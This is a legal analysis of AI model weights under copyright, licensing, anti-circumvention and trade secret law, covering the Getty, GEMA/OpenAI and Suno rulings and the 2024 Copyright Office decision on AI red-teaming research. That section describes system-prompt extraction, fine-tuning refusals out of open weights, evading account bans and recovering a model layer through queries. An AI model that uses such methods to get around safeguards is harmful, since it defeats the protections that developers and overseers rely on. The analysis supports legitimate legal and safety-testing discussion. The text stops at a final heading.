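Nobody can find the song by reading the weights, so researchers test for it. If they know what the training data contained, they can give the model a simple prompt and compare its answer with the original. They can also check how confident the model is. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the chance that it produces a whole passage is the product of those probabilities:

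chance of the passage = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it has about a 37% chance of producing a 100-token verse word for word. If it gives each one 50%, the chance is about 1 in 10³⁰. A long, accurate passage is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence. But it is evidence of memorisation only if the prompt was short or uninformative, because a model that repeats a verse the user has just typed in may not have memorised it.

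### Getty Images v. Stability AI

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK*).

Getty's remaining claim in *Getty Images v Stability AI* was about importing and distributing the finished model. UK law forbids importing an article, except for private and domestic use, if the importer knows or has reason to believe that it is an "infringing copy". An imported article can count as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. According to Adde (2026), Getty argued that this was true of the model's weights.

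In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*. American judges read the same word more narrowly in the tariff case about dental aligners. But she also held that an infringing copy must be a copy, and Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes her finding that the weights were purely the product of learned patterns and features and "have never contained or stored an infringing copy".

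Getty based its theory on how Stability made the weights, so it did not need to recover any particular photograph from them. A court could therefore reach a different result for a model that has memorised its training data. Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* likewise interprets the ruling as applying only to models trained abroad that do not store copies.

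The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, saying the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models and intangible articles such as software". Getty has a reasonable argument from the wording, since the import rule refers to the making of the article, and making these weights involved copying photographs. Stability can reply that those copies stayed on the training computers and that the weights that reached the UK are something separate. There is no reported decision on the appeal.

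### GEMA v. OpenAI

A week after the London ruling, a German court reached the opposite result about a different model. GEMA, which licenses music on behalf of composers and lyricists, had sued OpenAI over nine German song lyrics. The judgment is LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). (LG München I is the Munich Regional Court I, and the title means "unlawful reproduction through memorisation of works in and by an AI language model".)

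Both sides agreed that the lyrics were in the training data of the two models at issue, 4 and 4o. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions such as "What are the lyrics of [title]?" and then asked for the first and second verses. They put some of these questions to custom versions of ChatGPT with web search switched off and instructions to act as an expert on song lyrics. ChatGPT produced altered but clearly recognisable lyrics.

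OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked these answers. To show how a user could do this, it gave the model 13 riddles, including another word for "without breath" and the result of 6 times 6, and told it to join the answers. The result combined lines from the choruses of two of the songs. The court thought this example helped GEMA, because OpenAI's riddles had supplied the words one at a time, whereas GEMA had supplied little more than a title.

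EU law defines reproduction broadly, covering copies made by any means and in any form, in whole or in part. German courts look for a physical fixation of the work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, if necessary with the help of a device. The Munich judges held that the weights on OpenAI's servers were such a fixation, and that a chatbot and a screen made the lyrics perceptible. They compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards some of the sound, and to a type of JPEG that scatters a picture's information across the file. GEMA therefore didn't have to identify which weights held each song, and the court didn't have to decide exactly how memorisation works.

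OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them automatically for patterns. The court accepted that the exception covers copies made to assemble training data. It held that the exception does not cover a copy left in the finished model, because that copy serves no further analysis.

OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

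### The Suno ruling

In July 2026, the same court ruled against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. This time GEMA had sued over the music of six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". Suno had copied the recordings from YouTube by getting around a technical lock.

GEMA's testers typed in the original lyrics, the title and a general style, such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices", but no melody, harmony or rhythm. Munich Regional Court I (2026) reasoned that lyrics leave the tune open, since a composer can set the same words as a slow ballad or a fast dance song. The judges listened to the results, compared the scores and ruled out coincidence. They also cited a 2025 study by Roh and colleagues, who gave Suno's model nonsense words that sounded like the original lyrics and got music very close to the original.

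Suno argued that its model was far too small to store its training data, which included millions of recordings. The court replied that GEMA claimed only six songs. The reply is a good one, because a model too small to store all those recordings may still store a few of the most famous.

Suno's better argument was that making a certain output more probable is not the same as storing a copy of it. GEMA submitted one output for each song, after entering the same prompt between 4 times (for the refrain of "Mambo No. 5") and 176 times (for "Atemlos durch die Nacht"). Since Suno produces two tracks per prompt, GEMA may have chosen its "Atemlos" output from 352 tracks. GEMA said that other outputs infringed too, but didn't submit them.

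The court rejected GEMA's claim that Suno had made the songs available to the public at times of their choosing, because users might need many attempts to get one. But it held that a copy is still a copy even if it is hard to retrieve. That seems right for a long and distinctive tune, which would not turn up by chance in 352 attempts. For a short or conventional tune, a court should examine all the outputs, since a model that has only learned the genre might eventually produce something similar.

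The court went much further than the case required when it said that the exception for data mining doesn't cover training on copyrighted works if the best available techniques cannot prevent memorisation. Its earlier judgment had found that researchers have no complete solution. Together, the two statements could mean that the exception rarely applies to large models, although the court accepts that legislators meant it to cover machine learning. In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a comment on the OpenAI case, Wyczik objects that treating incidental memorisation as reproduction undermines the exception's purpose. This objection is strong against the court's statement about data mining, but weaker against the narrower holding that a company needs a licence for the songs its model has memorised.

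SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) noted in August that the judgment was not yet final.

### How far the rulings conflict

| Case | What the claimant relied on | Legal question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Getty v. Stability AI | Stability had copied photographs to train the weights | Are the weights an "infringing copy"? | No, because they store no copy |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | Simple questions produced the lyrics | Do the weights reproduce the work in any form? | Yes, for nine lyrics |
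| GEMA v. Suno | Lyrics, title and style produced the tunes, after up to 176 identical prompts | The same | Yes, for six songs |

TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* calls the difference over storage a "huge point of disagreement". Some of that disagreement comes from the evidence. If an English judge saw a simple prompt make a model produce a Getty photograph, she could find a copy in that model's weights without departing from the Getty ruling.

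But the reasoning differs too. The English judge contrasted learned patterns with a stored copy, while the Munich judges held that patterns detailed enough to regenerate a song are a stored copy. The Munich view is more convincing, because an MP3 file is also a set of numbers from which a machine calculates the sound. On that view, whether weights contain a copy depends on the work and the version of the model. A file may contain a copy of "Atemlos durch die Nacht" but not of an obscure song by the same writer.

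American law, much like German law, defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive it, directly or with a machine. But the fair use defence can make it less important whether weights contain copies. In a 2025 case against Anthropic, a federal judge in California assumed that the weights retained compressed copies of the plaintiffs' books and still held that training on them was fair use. When the Munich court applied American law to Suno's training in the United States, it distinguished the Anthropic case because the outputs in that case had not infringed copyright.

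### What a court can do about the weights

Neither Munich judgment orders the defendant to delete or retrain its model. The Suno order forbids Suno to store the six songs in Germany as parameters, to offer them to the public there through the model, or to use them for training in the United States. Suno has to choose how to comply, and can be fined up to €250,000 for each breach.

Output filters would help Suno comply with the ban on offering the songs to the public, but they don't change what the weights contain. To comply with the ban on storage, Suno would have to get a licence, retrain the model or keep the weights out of Germany. It told the court that it no longer kept any weights on German servers, but too late for the judges to consider. Moving the weights abroad would not by itself satisfy the rest of the order, since people in Germany could still get the songs by remote access.

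Retraining a model is slow and expensive. Conventus Law's *Germany landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court GEMA v OpenAI* says the court recognised that developers can't easily remove training data from a finished model, but still held them responsible for preventing further infringement. The court also refused to give OpenAI a grace period to make changes, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI loses German copyright lawsuit over song lyrics reproduction*.

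German law lets a copyright owner demand the destruction of unlawful copies unless this would be disproportionate. Destroying a large model over six songs would probably be disproportionate if the developer could buy a licence. In the United States, a judge can order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them. A judge who found that a model's outputs infringed might therefore be able to order the model's destruction without deciding whether its weights are a copy.

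Settlements can achieve more than these judgments did. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?*, a blog post on the Suno case, says that under record labels' deals with Suno and its rival Udio, newly trained, licensed models replace the older ones.

In Britain, the remedy for a successful claim like Getty's would mainly affect downloads. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the weights enter the UK only with the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion, because the web version runs on servers abroad. A court could stop Stability from supplying the file to British customers, but the company could still offer them the hosted model. Copyright law would then restrict open-weight releases more than closed models trained on the same photographs.

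An injunction against a developer can't recall openly released weights, because it doesn't bind the thousands of people who already have the file. If Suno had posted its weights, GEMA could have made the company take them down and asked other websites to do the same, but it would have had to find and sue anyone who kept a copy. On the Munich court's reasoning, someone in Germany who stored the weights on a laptop would also be reproducing the six songs, perhaps without knowing they were there.

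### Human authorship in the United States

Developers who want copyright in their own weights face a different obstacle, because American copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 2025 in a case brought by Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named his machine as the sole author of a picture. The court didn't decide how much a person must contribute to count as the author of a work made with a machine.

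A developer would say that its engineers are the authors and the training program is their tool, like a photographer's camera. The engineers choose the data, the architecture and the training method. But they have no particular set of numbers in mind, whereas a photographer can usually foresee the picture. If they trained the model again from different random starting values, they would get a different file that worked about equally well.

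The choice of training data may be creative, but that supports a claim to the dataset more than to the weights. The cost of training does not support a copyright claim, because the Supreme Court held in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that hard work alone does not earn copyright.

Henderson and Lemley point out that weights are functional. That does not by itself rule out copyright, because programs are functional too and the statute protects them. But a programmer can write the same function in many ways, and copyright protects those choices. No person makes such choices in setting weights, so calling weights software would not be enough to give the developer copyright.

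British law is more generous because it protects some computer-generated works that have no human author. It treats the person who made the arrangements for creating such a work as its author. A developer could argue that weights are a computer-generated program, and the Supreme Court's patent ruling on neural networks gives that argument some support. The developer would still have to show that the weights are original, and it is unclear what originality means for a work without a human author.

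### Program and database rights in the European Union

EU law protects a computer program that is its author's own intellectual creation. Kluwer Copyright Blog finds several obstacles to protecting weights on this basis: they are numbers rather than code in a programming language, no programmer controls them individually, and each one is functional. The last point rests on a CJEU ruling that expression dictated by its technical function is not original.

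The lack of human control seems the strongest of these objections. Compiled programs are also long strings of numbers, and function doesn't fully dictate the weights, since many different sets of numbers can do the same job. But the training process, rather than a person, settles on one of those sets.

The EU also has a database right, which requires investment instead of creativity. It lasts 15 years and lets the maker stop others from taking or reusing a substantial part of the contents. Only people and companies based in the EU qualify, so a French developer might have the right, but OpenAI would not have it for models made by its American company.

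A database is a collection of independent materials that are systematically arranged and individually accessible. In 2015 the CJEU held that a topographical map can qualify, because information taken from it can still be valuable to someone. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog, weights could also qualify on this broad approach. But the comparison is limited, because a single weight of 0.1 is uninformative without the rest of the network, while a hiker can use the position of one church without the rest of the map.

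The investment test is harder to pass. Money spent on finding, checking or presenting existing materials counts, but money spent on creating the materials does not. The CJEU made this distinction in 2004 in cases about sports fixtures and horse-racing data.

Suppose a French developer spends €5 million collecting and checking text and €45 million on the computation to train a model on it. The developer may have a database right in the collection of text because of the €5 million investment. On a straightforward reading, the €45 million doesn't count towards a right in the weights, because it was spent on creating new numbers.

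The Kluwer Copyright Blog offers two ways around this. The first is that the weights represent information that already existed in the training data, so training collects and organises it. The second is that training structures raw data, which could count as investment in presentation. Neither is very persuasive. The first could remove the distinction between collecting and creating data, because most newly created data represents something that existed before. The second fits a company that arranges records for people to consult, but people don't consult weights.

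If the right applied, it would help a developer against someone who copied the file, and perhaps against someone who distributed a fine-tuned version containing much of the original, but it would not stop distillation.

### The LLaMA takedown notices

In 2023, Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model only to people it approved, and someone leaked them within about a week. Meta sent takedown notices using a procedure in American copyright law, but no court ruled on whether it owned a copyright in the weights.

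Under that procedure, a company states that it believes in good faith that the material infringes copyright. The law protects a website from liability if it removes the material promptly, so most websites do so without investigating. But the person who posted the material can send a counter-notice, and the website can then restore it after 10 to 14 business days unless the company sues.

To keep a contested copy offline, Meta would therefore have had to go to court and prove that it owned copyright in the weights. Instead, it stopped sending notices. This doesn't prove that its claim was bad, since the copies were already spreading too fast for lawsuits to help. But the episode shows that a takedown notice can work even when the underlying right is doubtful, as long as no one contests it.

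### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Many developers release weights under licences that forbid uses such as disinformation or building a competing model. When the US government asked about the risks of open models in 2024, Meta cited its ban on certain high-risk uses of Llama 2. In its report that year, the agency that ran the inquiry suggested that officials might review model licences before developers release the weights. California's AI Transparency Act makes some licence terms mandatory.

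The strength of such a licence depends heavily on copyright. Copyright owners can sue anyone who copies their work without permission, even someone they have never dealt with. American courts have enforced open-source software licences this way, as in a 2008 case about programs for controlling model trains. If nobody owns copyright in the weights, people don't need permission to copy them, and the licence can bind only those who agreed to it as a contract.

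Suppose a developer posts weights under a licence that forbids mass surveillance. A start-up accepts the terms, downloads the file and gives a copy to a security firm, which uses it to track protesters. If the developer owned copyright in the weights, it could sue the security firm for copying them outside the licence and ask for an injunction. Without copyright, it would have no contract with the security firm to enforce. It might sue the start-up for passing on the file, if the licence forbade that, but it would have to show what it had lost.

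Even a claim under the contract with the start-up could fail in the United States. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright, and courts disagree about when a contract claim is equivalent. The Seventh Circuit enforced a licence on a database of telephone listings in 1996, while the Second Circuit rejected a website's contract claim over copied song lyrics in 2022. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competing to be even harder to enforce than bans on harmful use. That makes sense, because a ban on a harmful use such as surveillance restricts something other than copying.

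As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for money or an injunction over such terms, although some had suspended users' accounts. Suspending an account doesn't stop a user from running downloaded weights, because those run without the developer's servers.

The Kluwer Copyright Blog suggests that a database right would give open licences some force in Europe beyond contract law. However, the right would support a French developer's ban on surveillance but not an identical ban from an American company. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid, partly because private terms can deter honest safety research and protect companies from competition. A statute would bind the security firm whether or not it had agreed to it, and public authorities could enforce it even if the developer did not want to sue.

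## Anti-circumvention law: digital locks around weights

A developer that can't rely on copyright or a licence to protect its weights can still encrypt them. In the United States, section 1201 of the Copyright Act makes it unlawful to get past some digital locks, which lawyers call technological protection measures. Congress added the section in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) because it feared piracy on a vast scale.

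### What section 1201 forbids

Section 1201(a) covers locks that control access to a work, such as the encryption on a DVD. It bans bypassing these locks, and it separately bans making or supplying tools designed mainly to bypass them. The film studios used the ban on tools against Eric Corley. Section 1201(b) covers locks that let people open a work but stop them from copying it. It bans tools but not bypassing, so someone who bypasses only a copying lock doesn't violate section 1201, although the copying may infringe copyright.

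An access lock qualifies for protection only if people ordinarily need to apply "information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A password is information, and decryption is a process. The lock doesn't have to be strong. The trial judge in Corley's case rejected an argument that DVD encryption was too weak to qualify.

A successful claimant can choose damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each device instead of proving its losses, so a company that sold 1,000 unlocking tools could owe up to $2.5 million. Wilfully breaking the law for profit is also a crime.

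### A lock on something nobody owns

Section 1201's ban on bypassing digital locks covers only locks on "a work protected under this title", meaning the copyright code (statute reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 121*). If weights have no copyright, the ban doesn't cover encryption that guards only weights, however strong it is.

The Sixth Circuit applied this condition to printer cartridges in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004). Lexmark put a chip on its toner cartridges that exchanged a code with the printer, and the printer rejected cartridges that lacked the code. Static Control sold chips that imitated Lexmark's, so that other firms could refill used cartridges. Lexmark's chip also held a tiny program that estimated how much toner was left. The court concluded that copyright probably did not protect this program, so Section 1201 could not protect a lock on it.

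The printer also held a longer program that copyright did protect. The judges held that the code exchange did not control access to it, because anyone who bought the printer could read the program from its memory. They compared the arrangement to a house with a lock on the back door but none on the front.

A developer could respond to the first half of this ruling by encrypting its weights together with software it wrote, so that the lock also guards a protected work. Under the second half, that software would have to be unavailable elsewhere. Free inference code wouldn't help, because a lock doesn't control access to something people can get without it.

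### Garage doors and a game robot

Even when a lock guards a copyrighted work, courts disagree about whether bypassing it is unlawful if nobody infringes the copyright.

Chamberlain made garage door openers containing a program that changed the radio code after each use. Skylink sold a universal remote control that opened the doors without following the changing code. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), the Federal Circuit held that section 1201 requires a reasonable relationship between bypassing a digital lock and a right that copyright protects. Homeowners were entitled to use the software in openers they had bought, so Skylink won. The judges worried that any manufacturer could otherwise add one copyrighted sentence to its product, protect it with trivial encryption and stop customers from using a competitor's accessories.

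The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold Glider, a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically. Blizzard, which runs the game, used a program called Warden to detect and block such bots. The court held that players who used Glider broke their contract with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright. It still held MDY liable for supplying a tool to get past Warden, because it read section 1201(a) as giving copyright owners a separate right to control access.

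That liability covered only the live game world, which players reached through Blizzard's servers, and not the game's code, which they had on their own computers and could read without encountering Warden.

The Ninth Circuit has the better reading of the text, since section 1201(b) refers to "a right of a copyright owner" and the ban on bypassing access locks does not. Its ruling also binds federal trial judges in California, where many AI companies are based. The Federal Circuit hears mainly patent cases and takes a section 1201 dispute only when the case includes a patent claim. But the Federal Circuit's worry is serious for AI models, because a developer could easily add a short copyrighted program to an uncopyrighted weight file.

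### Encrypted weights in a customer's hands

Suppose a door camera unlocks the door for people whose faces it recognises. The model runs on the camera, and the maker encrypts the weights. A researcher buys a camera and decrypts the weights to find out why it makes more mistakes with dark-skinned people. A rival buys another, decrypts the weights and copies them into its own product.

| What the encryption guards | The researcher | The rival |
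| --- | --- | --- |
| Only weights, which have no copyright | No violation | No violation |
| Weights that do have copyright | *Chamberlain*: probably no violation if the research is fair use. *MDY*: a violation unless an exemption applies | A violation under both rulings |
| Weights without copyright, plus a protected program | *Chamberlain*: probably no violation. *MDY*: probably a violation unless an exemption applies | *Chamberlain*: probably no violation if the rival doesn't use the program. *MDY*: probably a violation |

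If weights have no copyright, the maker can't use section 1201 against the rival, the person it most wants to stop. Adding a protected program would give the maker a claim against the rival under *MDY*, but also one against the researcher. The Ninth Circuit left open whether fair use could be a defence to bypassing a lock, so the researcher can't rely on that defence.

A person who breaks a digital lock around model weights might have an exemption. The statute contains permanent ones, including for some security testing and for making programs work together. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary exemptions, on the Copyright Office's advice, where the ban keeps people from using a class of works lawfully. One temporary exemption covers good-faith security research on a device the researcher lawfully acquired.

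The exemption probably applies if the camera opens the door to strangers who resemble the owner, because that is a security flaw. It is less likely to apply if the camera only fails to recognise the owner's relatives, which looks more like bias. A temporary exemption covers only the act of bypassing the lock, so the researcher could not rely on it to give her decryption tool to other researchers.

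### The 2024 request to test hosted models

Companies that host their models don't have to lock files on customers' devices. They control use through accounts, rate limits (caps on how quickly someone can send prompts), filters and the model's training. Researchers who test these models for bias or dangerous answers often break the terms of use, and some feared they were also violating section 1201.

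Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office for a temporary exemption for research into bias in generative AI models. Several groups joined him and wanted the exemption to cover other harmful outputs as well. They included HackerOne, which organises security testing, and academics represented by Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records that its members and the academics sought protection for all good-faith "trustworthiness" research, beyond security and safety. The Justice Department and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such work.

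An app industry association, the bodies that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption, and a group of copyright owners opposed the request. They argued that it was far too broad and that the researchers had not identified any lock they needed to bypass. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, narrowed the question to hosted generative AI because that was where the researchers reported problems. She then considered whether each of the companies' controls legally counted as a lock.

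### Whether a ban or a refusal is a lock

A login system is clearly an access control under section 1201, because users must supply a password or other credential. Anyone who hacked it could violate the statute. But most federal trial courts that have considered the point say that a person who enters valid credentials has not bypassed anything, even if they had no permission to use them. Perlmutter therefore concluded that a researcher who opens a new account after a ban may be breaking a contract but is not violating section 1201. She also concluded that rate limits are not access controls, because complying with them means refraining from something, whereas the statute describes a lock that requires users to apply something, such as a password.

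A model's safeguards are harder to classify. Perlmutter described three kinds: filters, system prompts, and training that makes the model less likely to produce harmful text. In her view none of them controls access, because an almost infinite variety of prompts passes through and produces an answer. She also doubted that a cleverly worded prompt bypasses a safeguard in the legal sense, since the system processes it like any other.

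The U.S. Copyright Office cited evidence that safeguards are imprecise. In one study, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to defeat them. In another, a safeguard blocked 97–99% of harmful requests but also 2–5% of helpful ones. These figures don't settle whether a safeguard is legally a digital lock, because a weak lock can still qualify. A better reason to think a refusal isn't one is that authorised customers have nothing like a password to enter that would make the model comply, and getting an answer doesn't give anyone access to the weights.

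The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the Copyright Office on these exemptions, agreed with Perlmutter about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one kind of refusal. If a company trains its model not to reveal its system prompt, and a researcher gets the model to reveal it, the NTIA would treat that as bypassing a lock. This is a stronger case than most because the refusal protects a specific text that may be copyrighted. But the refusal still doesn't fit the definition well, since it offers no authorised way to reach the text.

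Henderson and Lemley also consider the argument that a company could train its model not to reproduce books it has memorised, then claim that the refusals are a lock on those books. They expect companies to avoid this claim because it would mean admitting that their models store copyrighted works, which authors are trying to prove against them. They also think section 1201 is unlikely to apply to openly released weights, since nobody has to get past a lock to download them. For the same reason, someone who fine-tunes the refusals out of an open-weight model is probably not violating section 1201. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident.

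### Why the researchers lost

Perlmutter thought the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright. She recommended refusing the exemption because the researchers had not shown that section 1201 was preventing their work, and the Librarian of Congress followed her advice in October 2024.

The evidence mostly concerned companies closing accounts. In one project, researchers ran only limited tests on Ernie, the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot, because repeated attempts led to suspension. In another, Midjourney banned an artist who was testing whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. He opened two more accounts and finished the project, but Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees. Neither example involved a threat to sue under section 1201, and an exemption would not have made either company restore an account.

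The NTIA gave more weight to researchers' stated fear of being sued. It noted that a breach of contract may cost less than a violation of section 1201, so the statute could deter people willing to break the terms of use. That is plausible, but the researchers couldn't name a project that anyone had abandoned because of section 1201. Perlmutter also worried that an exemption might imply that similar research not covered by an exemption was illegal.

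She was also concerned about letting people experiment on other people's computers. Running a large model costs money, and heavy testing could make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap access. The existing security exemption avoids this problem by requiring a lawfully acquired device or permission from the system's owner or operator. The NTIA asked her to read that exemption as covering at least some bias research, but she declined, partly because nobody had formally asked to expand it.

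The office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, said the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201" and that the refusal was not a judgement on it (IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024)). Some supporters saw this as good news. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* emphasises the finding that common testing techniques don't by themselves violate section 1201. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* says the decision reduced the legal risk but gave less protection than HackerOne had sought.

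Both assessments are fair. An exemption would have given researchers a firm defence for three years. Instead, they got an interpretation that may remain useful for longer but doesn't bind judges. The interpretation also concerns hosted models, so it offers little reassurance to someone who wants to decrypt the weights in a door camera.

### Protection for testers since 2024

The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) says that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which opponents have contested. The security research exemption should therefore continue, since the office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists it among those up for renewal. The office has grouped the contested exemption and the requests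 for new or broader ones into ten classes. Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027.

Researchers who want more than the 2024 interpretation would do best to document projects dropped because of section 1201, or to bring a case about locked weights on a device they own. A second request based on suspended accounts would probably fail for the same reason as the first.

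Someone who bypasses a model's restrictions may also face liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. In 2021, the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not violated the Act by looking up a licence plate for money, because he was entitled to use the database. Henderson and Lemley infer that a person with lawful access to a model doesn't violate the Act merely by breaking the terms of use or getting past a content filter. Others argue that a trained refusal closes off part of the model, so anyone who removes it gains unauthorised access to that part. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security research under the Act, but that policy doesn't stop private lawsuits or clearly cover research into bias.

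Companies can remove much of this risk, because section 1201 defines bypassing a lock as doing so "without the authority of the copyright owner". If the owner authorises a test, there is no violation. In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith testing of its own systems as authorised and not to sue over it. The promise binds only that company, so if a start-up adopts it for an app built on another company's model, the researcher may still need the other company's permission.

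A promise not to sue also doesn't stop a company from suspending a researcher's account. Longpre and colleagues made this point in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) and proposed that companies protect researchers from suspension too. That would address the problem for which the Copyright Office had the most evidence. Open weights solve it more completely, because researchers can test the model on their own computers. The academics noted in their filing that independent testing had concentrated on Meta's open models for this reason.

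### The European rules

EU law has separate rules for locks on computer programs and locks on other works, so a developer's rights depend on whether weights count as a program. The rules for programs, in the 2009 software directive, are more lenient. They require countries to act against people who distribute tools for bypassing a program's lock, or who hold such tools for commercial purposes, but only if the tools have no other intended purpose. They don't require countries to ban bypassing itself. A lawful user may also observe, study and test a program while running it, and a contract can't take that right away.

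The stricter rule, in the 2001 copyright directive, requires EU countries to prohibit both knowingly bypassing a digital lock and the tools for doing so. It covers works other than programs, as well as databases protected by the EU's database right. A French developer could therefore be better protected against circumvention if its weights were a database than if they were software, but weights probably don't qualify for the database right.

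In *Nintendo v. PC Box* (2014), the CJEU applied the stricter rule to video games because they contain graphics and sound as well as code. It added that the law protects a lock only against acts that need the copyright owner's permission, and that the lock must not go further than necessary to prevent them. This approach is closer to *Chamberlain* than to *MDY*, and would make it harder for a developer to gain legal protection for a lock on unprotected weights by packaging them with a protected work.

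The EU has no equivalent of the exemptions that the US grants every three years. Instead, the 2001 directive requires governments to step in if copyright owners don't enable certain lawful uses, including some scientific research. A researcher can ask the authorities for help under the national procedure, but this doesn't entitle her to break the lock herself.

British law makes the same distinction between programs and other works. If judges extended the UK Supreme Court's patent ruling on neural networks to copyright, encrypted weights would come under the more lenient rule. The maker of the door camera could then sue someone who sold a tool made only for unlocking it, but could not use that rule to sue the researcher who unlocked her own camera.

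## Trade secret law: secrecy, copying and outside scrutiny

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because few people have it. Unlike American copyright, it doesn't require a human author, and unlike the federal law on stolen goods, it doesn't require a physical form. Closed weights therefore fit this law well, but open weights don't fit it at all because their developer has released them publicly.

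### What makes a weight file a secret

American federal law uses the same definition of a trade secret in prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 and in private lawsuits under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA). It covers business, scientific and technical information, "whether tangible or intangible", including formulas, programs and codes. The information must have economic value because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

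The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive has much the same test, and Britain copied the definition into its own regulations in 2018. Under the directive, a secret can be the "precise configuration and assembly" of parts that are individually well known. This describes weights closely, since the arrangement of a trillion numbers can be secret even though any one of them, such as 0.1, is not.

Neither definition depends on whether weights are software or data. The law firm Beck Reed Riden concludes in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that the weights of leading models "comfortably satisfy" the American test.

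The file's value comes from the money it would save a rival. Beck Reed Riden cites a report that ChatGPT-5 cost more than $2 billion to develop. A competitor with the weights could sell a similar service without spending that money. The file can lose most of this value without a leak if another developer gives away an equally good model, though it may still hold clues to how its developer trained it.

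A developer can store its weights on a cloud company's servers without losing secrecy if that company has promised confidentiality. Answering prompts doesn't usually reveal the weights, but in 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered a complete layer from each of two small OpenAI models by sending queries that cost less than $20. OpenAI then changed its interface. Those layers were arguably never secret, because anyone could have obtained them cheaply, but the rest of the weights were secret.

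The protective measures have to be reasonable, not perfect. Suppose a developer encrypts its weights, limits access to 50 engineers, logs every access and has the engineers sign confidentiality agreements. It should keep its trade secret rights even if a hacker gets in. A developer that leaves its weights in a folder open to 3,000 employees and contractors might lose those rights.

The DTSA prohibits acquiring a trade secret by improper means, or using or disclosing it in breach of a duty of confidence. The criminal statute expressly covers copying, downloading and uploading, so taking a copy of the weights can be an offense even if the developer still has its own.

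### How a developer loses the secret

Publishing model weights permanently ends their trade secret protection, but the developer can still keep its training code, data and methods secret.

A person who leaks a trade secret is liable, but the owner may still lose the secret. A DVD industry group sued people who had reposted DeCSS, the program at issue in Eric Corley's case. In 2004 a California appeals court refused to uphold an injunction because the program had probably spread too widely to be secret by the time the group requested one. The court added that a brief or obscure posting need not destroy a secret. A developer that gets stolen weights taken down from a little-known forum within an hour may therefore keep its rights. Meta would have had a much weaker case once copies of LLaMA had spread across the internet.

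Trade secret law also permits independent discovery and reverse engineering (taking apart or testing a product to learn how it works). This matters for weights inside devices, such as the encrypted model in a door camera. After a company decrypted the program in a coin-sorting mechanism made by Mars, the English High Court held in 1999 that the program wasn't confidential, because anyone could buy the machine and anyone with the skill could decrypt it. Mars could still rely on copyright and database rights. If neither right covers a camera's weights, its maker might have no claim against a rival that bought the camera and extracted them.

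Weights can also contain someone else's secrets. Beck Reed Riden describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of books that were not in the fine-tuning material. Even when fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels, GPT-4o reproduced text by dozens of other authors, so that text must already have been in the weights. The firm infers that confidential business documents could resurface in the same way. This is plausible, but the researchers tested published books, which probably appear in training data far more often than an internal memo does.

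### What Linwei Ding took from Google

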